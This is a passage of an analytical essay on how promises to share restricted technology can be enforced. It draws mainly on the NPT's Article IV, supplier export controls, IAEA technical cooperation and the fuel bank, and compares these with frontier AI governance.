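# Enforcing benefit-sharing obligations on holders of restricted technology: nuclear power, the deep seabed, pandemic vaccines and frontier AI

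## What it takes to enforce a promise to share benefits

A benefit-sharing obligation requires those who hold a technology or resource to give others a share of its products, its income, its use or the know-how behind it. Such obligations usually come from a bargain in which a few states or firms keep something valuable, and the others, who accept a restriction or are shut out, get a share of the benefits in return. States struck one such bargain over peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968). They struck another over the deep seabed in the Law of the Sea Convention (1982), which provided for the Enterprise, a company that would mine on behalf of all parties. Since 2011, the World Health Organization has made a third kind with vaccine manufacturers, through a contract known as SMTA2 that exchanges influenza virus samples for vaccines and other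 supplies.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) names the United States and China as the main states whose companies build them. These systems may bring both large gains and serious dangers, so Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that states accept common controls in return for access to advanced chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had earlier suggested offering access to safe AI systems as the incentive.

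There is also a purely moral case for sharing. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it, but they offer no detailed plan for delivering the benefit. A claim based on a bargain belongs only to those who gave something up, but it has the practical advantage that they may be able to take back what they gave. It is far from obvious that this is enough to enforce the promise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question what recourse would exist if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements.

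### Six questions

Nuclear fuel, seabed minerals, vaccines and AI systems have little in common physically, but we can compare the promises to share them by asking the same questions about each promise.

1. Who owes the benefit, a state or a firm? A firm has assets that a national court can seize. A state answers, for the most part, only before bodies it has agreed to.
2. Is the amount fixed? An accountant can compute a percentage of output. Nobody can compute "appropriate support".
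3. What event makes the benefit due? It may be a date, a first sale or the declaration of an emergency. A debtor who controls the event also controls the debt.
4. Who can claim, and before which body? Many promises run to "developing countries" or "all humanity", and neither of those can file a suit.
5. What does the debtor lose by defaulting?
6. Can a government stop performance? By an export ban or a requisition, a government can prevent a willing firm from delivering what it owes. Such an act is a state override.

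An obligation is enforceable when an identified party can demand performance before a court or other body, and when defaulting would leave the debtor worse off than performing. Many obligations that lawyers call binding do not meet both conditions.

### Binding and enforceable

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, gave political scientists and lawyers a common way to describe how legalized an international agreement is, using three measures. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that their conduct under it is subject to the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given outsiders to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

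The three vary independently. Abbott and colleagues rated a range of agreements as high or low on each, but warned that the ratings are indicative and not a strict ranking. Five of their examples show how the combinations differ.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
| Competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
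| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

A promise to share benefits is hard to enforce when its terms are vague and no independent body applies them. The 1985 ozone convention had both weaknesses, since its duties were binding but mostly written in general or hortatory language, and its parties set up no such body. Abbott and colleagues point out that when outside authority is this weak, states end up interpreting for themselves the vague rules that should govern them. Vagueness does much less damage when a court can settle what a rule means. The European competition rules were also loosely drafted, but European judges and officials built a detailed body of law from them.

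Negotiators can deliberately weaken a duty while leaving it formally binding. They can make it contingent on national priorities, ask a state only to "endeavour" to do something, or add an escape clause. Most arms control agreements, for example, let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and Snidal (2000) stress in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states and firms often prefer softer arrangements to precise, binding ones with a third party in charge. A technology holder that needs other states' signatures now but would rather deliver the benefits later has an obvious reason to prefer softer terms too.

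Even a top score on all three measures would not show that a promise will be kept. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could investigate whether more law produces more compliance. Their scheme covers quite well who owes, how much they owe and where disputes are heard, but it was not meant to measure what the debtor loses by failing to pay.

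### Effort and outcome

The wording of a duty also decides what a claimant has to prove. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to make an effort, from an obligation of result, which is a duty to deliver a stated outcome. The International Court of Justice relied on this distinction in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under the Paris Agreement, every party has an obligation of result to prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate plan, and anyone can check whether the plan exists. Each party also has an obligation of conduct to make its best efforts to achieve what the plan contains, so a government that makes those efforts but misses its target has not breached it.

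The Court added that the two types of obligation are not strictly separate and that neither is automatically more onerous. An obligation of conduct in environmental law requires due diligence, so a state must use all the means at its disposal, which can be a heavy burden. Such an obligation is difficult for a creditor to enforce because proving a failure of effort requires showing what the debtor could have done but did not, and the debtor holds most of that evidence.

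Duties to share technology tend to take the weaker form, which requires effort rather than a result. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who pays*, a commentary on the Court's opinion, quotes two neighbouring clauses of the 1992 UN climate convention. Under the first, developed countries must take "all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance as appropriate" the transfer of technology to developing countries. Under the second, they "shall provide financial resources". The finance clause reads like a promise of a result, but the convention doesn't assign any country a sum, so a claimant would struggle to show that a given government had paid too little.

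### Remedies

When a state breaks a treaty and injures another, it owes reparation in the form of restitution if possible and money otherwise. Collecting reparation is hard, and the injured state often has to rely on what it can do itself.

A state denied its promised benefits can try to suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). The breach must be material, meaning that a party has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the other parties can suspend or terminate it as a group only by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state, and any other party may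 suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position.

Suspension frees the creditor from its own obligations, but the threat to suspend is only as strong as the creditor's ability to use that freedom. Suppose a state accepted the limits on frontier AI research that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes, and the promised benefits never came. The state could resume the research, but that would worry the holders much only if it had chips and trained staff.

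A defaulter may also have an excuse under the Vienna Convention, which covers impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances (FCDO, 1980). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks one likely use of the second excuse is when a state outside an AI agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A holder could give the same reason for no longer sharing, but the test is strict: the change must be unforeseen, undo an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transform their remaining obligations.

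Countermeasures are the other form of self-help. The injured state withholds something it owes the defaulter, such as a trade concession, until the defaulter complies. The response must be proportionate and may not involve force. A state may also take unfriendly but lawful steps at any time, such as cutting off aid. These measures work only if the state can withhold something the defaulter needs, and in benefit-sharing the holder usually has more of that leverage than the recipient. Dennis and colleagues list as an attraction of sharing AI benefits that holders could tie access to compliance with safety rules, and as a danger that powerful states could use access to coerce weaker ones. Both are forms of leverage over recipients, so neither helps a recipient obtain a share it has not received.

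An international court can hear a claim only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance through a treaty clause or later for the particular dispute. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, so nobody can sue a vaccine maker or an AI company there. If the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto enforcement.

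Contracts offer a more direct route. A firm that signs a contract with an arbitration clause cannot withdraw its consent to arbitration when a dispute arises. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 states to recognise and enforce foreign arbitral awards, with a short list of exceptions such as public policy. The creditor can therefore pursue the firm's bank accounts and property wherever the firm does business. However, the creditor normally receives money, often years later, which is a poor substitute for vaccine doses that were due during a pandemic. Contracts also contain force majeure clauses, which release a party when events beyond its control prevent performance. An export ban may well qualify, in which case the firm owes nothing and the creditor has no contractual claim against the government that imposed the ban, because that government never signed the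 contract.

### When a debtor performs

Suppose the debtor has no conscience and simply compares costs. It performs when

C < pL + D

Here C is the cost of performing, including what the debtor could have earned by using the goods otherwise. L is the value of what the debtor loses if others sanction it for defaulting, whether trade, supplies or money that a tribunal awards against it, and p is the probability that this sanction follows. D is any deposit that the debtor forfeits. D is not multiplied by p because somebody else already holds the deposit, but it should be discounted separately if the holder might hesitate to declare it forfeit.

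Real governments and firms also care about reciprocity, their reputation and the institutions they belong to, all of which Abbott and colleagues list among the reasons states comply. The inequality is useful for identifying the promises that even a debtor with no goodwill would keep.

Scholars have worked hardest on the right-hand side of the formula in climate policy. *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* notes that penalties under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on emissions, were not legally binding and that a country could refuse them without further consequence, so p was close to zero. It proposes that each country deposit a significant sum at ratification, add to it every year until the commitment period begins, and get a full refund only if it meets its target. McEvoy (2013) analyses the same scheme in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental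 agreements using a deposit-refund system* and explains that it is used because a penalty has to be large enough to deter and credible enough that others will actually impose it.

Those two requirements conflict. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that potent trade restrictions may not be credible. A boycott severe enough to frighten a large economy also hurts the countries that impose it, so raising L can lower p. Barrett also insists that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. A deposit big enough to guarantee performance may deter the debtor from signing.

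Frontier AI seems to do poorly on this test. Finke assumes the pessimistic case, in which the parties to an agreement have no technical way to halt one another's AI development, and concludes that reputation would then be the main reason to comply. Reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which he regards as uncertain. If a holder no longer needs its partners, L is small.

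The cost of performing, C, can also change after everyone has signed. If a supplier has posted no deposit and is certain to pay a $9 million penalty for defaulting, it delivers when C is $2 million but defaults when C is $25 million, because paying the penalty is then cheaper.

The 2 is an invented figure for a calm market. The other figures come from a dispute over liquefied natural gas, an ordinary commodity, that Pakistan had bought on long-term contracts. In The News' *Backing out of LNG term cargo*, a Pakistani official estimated that the Italian company Eni had sold a cargo priced at $25 million under its contract for about $50 million on the open market. After a $9 million penalty, Eni would have been roughly $16 million ahead. The and penalty was 30 per cent of the cargo price, which on $25 million would be $7.5 million, but Eni would have gained with either penalty. Eni blamed its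 supplier at the time and later denied having benefited, according to Bloomberg's *Italian Oil Giant Earned $550 Million Reneging on Pakistan LNG, Nonprofit Says* (2023). Using government data, Bloomberg itself counted at least four of twelve shipments that Eni failed to deliver in the year to February 2023, while Pakistan suffered widespread blackouts.

Even the 30 per cent penalty was uncertain. A Pakistani energy official told S&P Global (2022) that another supplier, Gunvor, had always claimed force majeure to avoid paying it. When Eni failed to deliver a cargo in August 2021, the state importer told The News that it wanted a replacement cargo in January 2022 instead of the penalty. A buyer still needs the seller during a shortage, so p can fall just as C rises. A penalty tied to the market price of the undelivered gas would at least have risen with the temptation to sell it elsewhere.

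## The 1968 promise of peaceful nuclear technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, promised peaceful nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons. Unlike Pakistan's gas contracts, it did not fix a price, a quantity or a penalty.

Those states' own obligations were much more definite. Article II, as printed in the *Text of the Treaty* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), bars them from making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and from seeking help in making them. Article III requires them to accept international inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These duties do not apply to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

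### From Atoms for Peace to Geneva

Offers of nuclear help are older than the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 but never became the main supplier. According to Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), governments mostly supplied fissile material through bilateral agreements, partly because these covered long periods. The NPT required states without nuclear weapons to renounce them generally, so those states had reason to ask for more in return.

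Shaker was a member of the Egyptian delegation to the talks, which an eighteen-nation committee held in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee, wrote the drafts and decided which amendments to accept. The UN General Assembly had told the negotiators in 1965 to find an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In August 1966, the committee's eight non-aligned members asked for an explicit statement that nuclear assistance to developing countries would increase.

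The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 recognised only a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in exchanges of information. Several delegations then tried to turn these rights into obligations on suppliers.

Mexico proposed that parties able to contribute to other countries' peaceful programmes should have a "duty to contribute, according to their ability". Its delegate wanted "a true legal obligation" but conceded that its practical value would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. Canada worried that recipients would take "duty" to mean that suppliers had to meet every request. The British delegate feared that some countries would expect "to receive for nothing what other countries have worked hard to produce". In January 1968, the co-chairs settled on a duty to "co-operate in contributing", which Shaker considers weaker than a duty to contribute.

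Italy planned to build nuclear power stations, but most of the world's enriched uranium came from the United States. In August 1967, Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers transfer set amounts of fissile material to non-nuclear states at a reduced price. The committee praised the plan, which would have attached a quantity and a price to the promise, but never seriously examined it. Italy tried again in February 1968 with a clause on the supply of fuel and equipment. The co-chairs eventually added "equipment" and "materials" to the list of things to be exchanged. An assurance that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear fuel appeared only in the General Assembly resolution that commended the treaty, and that resolution does not oblige anyone to sell fuel.

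Nigeria was more successful. Its delegate argued that a right to take part in an exchange means little if the other side does not have to take part, and the final text included an undertaking to "facilitate" the exchange. Nigeria also wanted every party to report each year to the IAEA on the nature, extent and results of its nuclear cooperation, and wanted the agency to circulate the reports. The United States objected that compulsory reports would be burdensome, and Nigeria dropped the idea in March 1968. A state that suspected it was getting less than its share would therefore have no common record to prove it.

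### Article IV, phrase by phrase

The "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy appears in a saving clause, which begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting". Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, explains that states already had this right as part of their sovereignty and that the treaty recognises it. All parties must therefore not interpret the treaty as removing the right. The clause does not require any of them to supply a reactor, so there is no delivery to measure. Industrial states still cared about the clause. In 1967 Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament that his country's future as a modern industrial state depended on the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

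The phrase "in conformity with Articles I and II" limits the right to activities that do not break the ban on acquiring nuclear explosives. It also restricts suppliers, because Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else acquire a bomb. A finished bomb is an obvious breach, but an enrichment plant is much harder to judge because it increases the proportion of uranium-235 and can make either reactor fuel or, if the operator enriches further, material for a weapon.

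The words "undertake to facilitate" create a positive duty for all parties, including the poorest. But a government could facilitate exchange by licensing exports, admitting foreign students or publishing research, and the article does not specify how much of this is enough.

The treaty requires parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" but sets no amount and names no one to judge what is possible. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the Senate that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to do so, and that reciprocity might well be a factor. On that view, a country with little to offer could expect to receive less.

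States "in a position to do so" have a second duty, to cooperate in developing peaceful applications further, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". The Soviet delegate understood the phrase "in a position to do so" to mean the most advanced states, starting with the nuclear powers. However, the treaty does not list these states, and Shaker observes that the same country could contribute to its neighbours and benefit from states more advanced than itself. The treaty also sets no minimum contribution.

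Shaker concludes that suppliers could also help states outside the treaty, partly because the second duty applies "especially", and so not only, in the territories of non-nuclear parties. At a conference of non-nuclear states in September 1968, Pakistan proposed limiting nuclear assistance to countries that had signed the NPT, renounced nuclear weapons in some other binding way or accepted safeguards. India, the apparent target, and several other countries objected, and the conference removed the restriction. A country could therefore still hope for nuclear aid without renouncing nuclear weapons.

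### The contrast with Article III

The same negotiators wrote a duty that others could check in Article III. It requires each non-nuclear party to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which lets the agency verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

| | Article III: safeguards | Article IV: peaceful technology |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | Each non-nuclear-weapon state | All parties for exchange; those "in a position" for further cooperation |
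| Performance | A safeguards agreement covering all nuclear material in peaceful activities | Facilitating exchange and cooperating in contributions, with no stated amount |
| Deadline | Talks begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or on joining if later; agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks | None |
| Monitor | IAEA inspectors | None |
| Body that can find a breach | IAEA Board of Governors | None |

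The trade rules are also asymmetric. Article III forbids every party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply, but no rule obliges a supplier to sell once the buyer has accepted safeguards. Article III also directs that safeguards should avoid hampering economic development. This limits how inspections are carried out but does not entitle the buyer to a delivery.

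Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, complains that IAEA inspections failed to find covert reactors and fuel-making plants. Still, the agency has a procedure for declaring a state non-compliant, and its board used that procedure against Iran in 2005. A state that believes it has received too little of the benefits promised in Article IV can complain at the treaty's review conferences, but they cannot order a supplier to deliver.

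Disappointed states would also struggle to add a stronger duty later. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA board. Any supplier in those two groups can therefore block an amendment that would set an amount of assistance or create a tribunal. A party may instead withdraw on three months' notice under the treaty's escape clause. This option gives it some leverage, but leaving the treaty is unlikely to encourage suppliers to sell it a reactor.

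### What suppliers owe

Many developing countries regard Article IV as a promise of access. According to Goodman, they argue that the "fullest possible exchange" should cover the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel). They point out that the treaty does not distinguish "sensitive" technologies from others.

Goodman himself, a retired US State Department official writing for the Arms Control Association, takes a narrower view. He argues that the second paragraph creates obligations to facilitate exchange and to contribute, but no right to any specific technology.

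The wording and the drafting history are both evidence of a duty. The negotiators wrote "undertake" and "shall", and added the undertaking after Nigeria complained that a right alone was inadequate. When the United States presented the final text in May 1968, its delegate described the exchange as "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and others able to contribute.

The claim to the whole fuel cycle is much weaker, because the negotiators had rejected proposals to guarantee fuel and to impose a plain duty to contribute. At the September 1968 conference, Switzerland was still asking for access to advanced technology that the nuclear powers had kept secret, including enrichment. It argued that a balance of obligations would need precise undertakings from the nuclear powers, which suggests that it did not think Article IV contained any. The conference only invited those powers to advise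 the IAEA on the possibility of declassifying information.

The US government made the opposing case at the 2005 review conference. Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, argued on its behalf that the phrase "fullest possible" allows for limits on cooperation, and that no party has to cooperate with a particular state or hand over a particular technology. Ford added that suppliers should refuse help they believe would encourage proliferation, since Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others make a bomb. Ford also noted that the preamble promises the "benefits" of peaceful applications, and that a country can have nuclear electricity by buying fuel abroad, without owning an enrichment plant.

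Others would limit the right to develop the technology as well as the duty to supply it. In Sokolski's volume, Robert Zarate argues that Article IV qualifies its "inalienable right" in three ways, and he uses them to develop a test from a 1993 legal memorandum by Eldon Greenberg. Greenberg would presume that an activity was not peaceful if it carried great proliferation risks, had no reasonable civilian justification and could not be reliably safeguarded. Sokolski doubts that a "benefit" can include something that loses money and brings its owner close to a bomb. In the same book, Ford makes access depend on "safeguardability", meaning whether inspectors could detect misuse early enough for other states to respond.

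Ford's argument is stronger on supply. The failed amendments are strong evidence that no supplier promised a particular plant or quantity of fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission also told the Senate in 1969, before the treaty entered into force, that the United States would not have to meet all requests.

The narrower view of the right itself is harder to reconcile with the record. According to Goodman, American negotiators told other states that enrichment under safeguards was not prohibited, and the Johnson administration repeated this to the Senate in 1968. Ford concedes in his later chapter that the text does not rule out the access reading. In 2006, Sokolski told a congressional hearing he thought Ford had wanted to say in 2005 that countries had no automatic right even to develop these technologies at home, but that the government had not approved that statement.

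Ford's account of supply also has a problem. He allows suppliers to consider their own national requirements, so a government could refuse everything and call the result "the fullest possible exchange". The undertaking would then add nothing, even though its drafters accepted it in response to a demand for more than a right. A more plausible reading is that a supplier breaches Article IV if it refuses all cooperation with a compliant state for no reason, but not if it offers research reactors and training while withholding an enrichment plant. This reading imposes a real obligation of conduct, but a supplier can meet it with very little cooperation.

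### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The negotiators were more specific about peaceful nuclear explosions. The non-nuclear states had renounced all nuclear explosive devices, including any they might have used to dig canals or harbours. Brazil tried twice to preserve the right to make such devices and failed. In Article V, the parties instead promised to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that non-nuclear parties could obtain the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination. The charge for the devices was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. An international body with adequate representation of non-nuclear states was to provide the service, and talks on this were to begin as soon as possible.

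Article V therefore had a pricing rule and a delivery channel, which Article IV lacked. But it still let the states that owed the service decide whether there would be anything to deliver. Mexico had first proposed requiring the nuclear-weapon states to provide the service. Britain objected that this might force it to develop a technology it did not want and could not afford, and the final text placed the duty on every party. In 1970, the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that Article V set no specific level of effort and no timetable.

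The idea had serious backing in 1968. The United States had a programme called Plowshare to develop civil uses for nuclear explosives, which pack a lot of energy into a small space. Shaker gives the example of a 25-kiloton device that fits into a borehole less than a metre wide, whereas the equivalent TNT would need a spherical cavity 30 metres across. Engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to excavate canals and release natural gas trapped in rock. Egypt considered using them to help channel Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a low-lying part of its Western Desert, to generate electricity.

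Nuclear excavation, however, threw radioactive material into the air. In December 1968, five months after the NPT opened for signature, the United States exploded a 35-kiloton device called Schooner in Nevada, and monitoring stations in Canada detected the radioactivity. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible, so most excavation projects would have needed a change in the law. Plowshare's budget fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to about $1 million in 1977, and the United States carried out no peaceful explosions after 1973. Conventional methods had proved preferable on economic, environmental and political grounds.

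Soviet engineers persisted longer and reported some successes, including putting out a gas-well fire with a nuclear explosion. But Sokolski concludes that ordinary explosives were far cheaper for civil engineering once the cost of cleaning up radioactive debris was included. India, which had not joined the NPT, described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful, and many governments suspected that such projects were a cover for weapons work. According to Sokolski, no state had applied for or offered an explosion under Article V by 2010.

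It would be difficult to call this a breach, since the parties had promised to share only "potential benefits", and these never materialised. The treaty did not entitle the non-nuclear states to anything in their place, and those states remained bound by their renunciation of nuclear explosives.

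## How the nuclear promise was kept and limited, 1974 to 2026

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 changed the terms on which other countries could buy nuclear technology. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States, and had promised both governments that it would use these supplies peacefully. Suppliers concluded that they could no longer rely on buyers' promises, and they agreed on stricter rules among themselves without seeking the approval of the NPT's other members.

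### Suppliers set the conditions

Since 1971 a committee of exporters had met to agree on which equipment needed safeguards under Article III. After the Indian test, a group of countries including France, which had not yet joined the treaty, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its first guidelines, which Goodman dates to 1977, called for safeguards and physical protection for whatever members sold, and for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Members adopt the guidelines, which are not a treaty, by consensus and apply them through their own export licences. Countries that only buy have no vote.

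The US Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act ended exports of reactors and fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not place its entire nuclear industry under IAEA inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Congress also told the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that buyers would need American consent to reprocess American fuel, and would have to return supplies on request if they exploded a nuclear device or abandoned safeguards.

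Consent rights also affected states in good standing. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, and a year later it had to negotiate with the Carter administration before it could start its own reprocessing plant at Tokai.

The act affected India more directly. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, but India refused the full-scope safeguards that the act required. President Carter approved two more shipments in 1980 against the advice of the US nuclear regulator, and the Senate allowed them by a margin of two votes. France took over as supplier in 1982. A later statute had cut off deliveries that an earlier agreement promised, which makes this a state override in the sense used earlier.

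Other suppliers did not adopt the full-scope condition as a group until 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme with the help of imported equipment. The NSG responded by requiring full-scope safeguards for new nuclear exports and adding controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

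The 1992 rule favoured most NPT members, because they already accepted full-scope safeguards while India, Pakistan and Israel did not. It resembled a restriction that Pakistan had proposed in 1968, hoping to shut India out. When the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition for new supply and agreed that non-nuclear members should receive preferential treatment in peaceful nuclear cooperation.

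In 2011 the NSG tightened the rules on enrichment and reprocessing. A buyer now has to belong to the NPT, comply with it and have an Additional Protocol in force, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear plants, obtained a temporary alternative to the Protocol. The NPT does not require an Additional Protocol, so suppliers had made part of the exchange depend on a duty outside the treaty. Suppliers should also, as far as practicable, provide enrichment plants as "black boxes", which the buyer can run without receiving the knowledge needed to copy them.

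It would still be hard to show that these rules break Article IV, since the negotiators had refused to guarantee any particular technology. Goodman points out that the NPT does not bar suppliers from adding conditions. He also reports the suppliers' argument that controls make trade easier by reassuring sellers that nobody will divert the goods to weapons.

Goodman sees little empirical evidence for the complaint that export controls infringe developing countries' rights. That may be correct, but such evidence would be hard to collect. There is little public record of refused licences, and none of the orders that discouraged buyers never placed. The annual reports that Nigeria wanted in 1968 might have settled the question.

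### The exception for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced a plan for civil nuclear trade. Congress changed American law to allow it, and on 6 September 2008 the NSG's 45 members exempted India from the full-scope condition. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had pressed for tougher terms, including an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb, but the final text provided only for consultations.

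India agreed to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on testing and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. It kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors to inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then ran the IAEA, supported the arrangement because it would bring more of India's programme under inspection.

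States that had joined the NPT had given up much more for the same access. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs before it joined in 1991. India never joined, and Sokolski stresses that it had already broken its pledges about American and Canadian aid. He adds that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea soon asked for similar treatment. China continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which has no waiver, arguing that an agreement made before China joined the NSG covered them.

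The waiver took away an advantage NPT members had held over outsiders, which the suppliers had created in 1992 and all the parties had endorsed in 1995. Uranium remained available to members after 2008, so a member would struggle to prove a loss. Those that had given up weapons partly for that advantage could not take back their renunciation, and no court or committee had the power to review the suppliers' decision.

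India succeeded because it offered reactor vendors a large market and Washington wanted it as a strategic partner. A small state that has kept every promise lacks that leverage. The 2011 rules did restore a little of the difference between NPT members and non-members, since they still reserve enrichment and reprocessing technology for members.

### What the IAEA delivered

For most developing countries, nuclear cooperation means the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, experts and equipment. Much of this work is unrelated to electricity. One project expands radiotherapy for cancer, and another sterilises male insects with radiation so that populations of disease-carrying species collapse.

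Goodman puts the agency's annual spending on such assistance at $2.5 million in 1968 and $156 million in 2024, the latter about 50 per cent more than rising prices, population and IAEA membership can explain. That extra growth averages roughly 0.7 per cent a year. According to the Vienna Group of Ten, whose members are mostly Western NPT states, 146 IAEA member states had taken part in technical cooperation by 2024, including 35 of the least developed countries. Split evenly among the 146 states, the 2024 spending would come to a little over $1 million each.

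Most of this money is voluntary. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set a target of €98 million for "voluntary contributions" to the main fund, up from €96 million the year before. The agency suggests a share for each member but cannot compel payment. In 2024, according to IAEA figures, 111 of 177 members (63 per cent) paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it, and 50 paid nothing.

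The agency also has a regular budget, to which every member must pay an assessed share. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets out plans for both kinds of funding.

| Funds for 2026 | Amount | Who pays | If a payer defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | €439.0 million | All members, by assessment | The member owes the agency a debt, and loses its vote once arrears reach two years' contributions |
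| Core technical cooperation projects | €92.1 million expected | Members, voluntarily | No debt arises |
| Extra contributions to technical cooperation | €35.0 million expected | Donors that choose to give | No debt arises, unless the donor has signed a separate agreement |
| National participation costs | €2.0 million expected | Countries that receive the projects | The agency can hold back their projects |

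The regular budget provides €171.4 million for inspection and other verification, so the duty that Article III puts on non-nuclear states has secure funding. It also pays for some benefits, including €48.5 million for nuclear techniques in health, farming and similar fields, and €31.1 million for managing technical cooperation. But the technical cooperation projects themselves depend on voluntary contributions. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments for "predictable and sustainable" money for the fund that supports them, as WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reported.

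Because of this difference, the IAEA can demand assessed contributions from its members, but a country waiting for a radiotherapy machine has no claim against a government that gave nothing to the fund. Nor does it have a right to a fixed share of what the fund collects.

The treaty has still helped to raise money. At the 2010 review conference, the United States and Japan helped to launch the Peaceful Uses Initiative, through which donors finance IAEA projects that the fund does not cover. The United States pledged $50 million over five years towards a goal of $100 million. Goodman says donors gave more to projects in NPT countries to show that membership brought benefits. The five-yearly conferences seem to have given donors a deadline and an audience, though the conferences had no power to make anyone pay.

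### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Suppliers also offered fuel as a substitute for enrichment technology. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable access to reactor fuel for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Sokolski lists Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina among the states unwilling to give up what they considered a right.

The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank requires no such surrender. The agency's board approved it in 2010, and the first uranium arrived at a plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, in October 2019. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough for the core of one large power reactor. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway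 and Kazakhstan also contributed.

A country can apply if its fuel supply has failed and it cannot buy from anyone else. It must have full-scope safeguards, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any problem with the country's compliance. The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies, and the country pays the market price in advance so that the agency can replace the stock.

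Of the nuclear arrangements, the bank comes closest to a deposit. The agency already owns the uranium, so a supplier that changes its mind cannot withhold it. But a buyer still depends on the director general's decision and on transport through Russia or China, because the bank is in Kazakhstan, which has no access to the ocean. No country drew on the bank in its first five years, perhaps because the commercial market worked well and none needed to.

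### The Marshall Islands go to court

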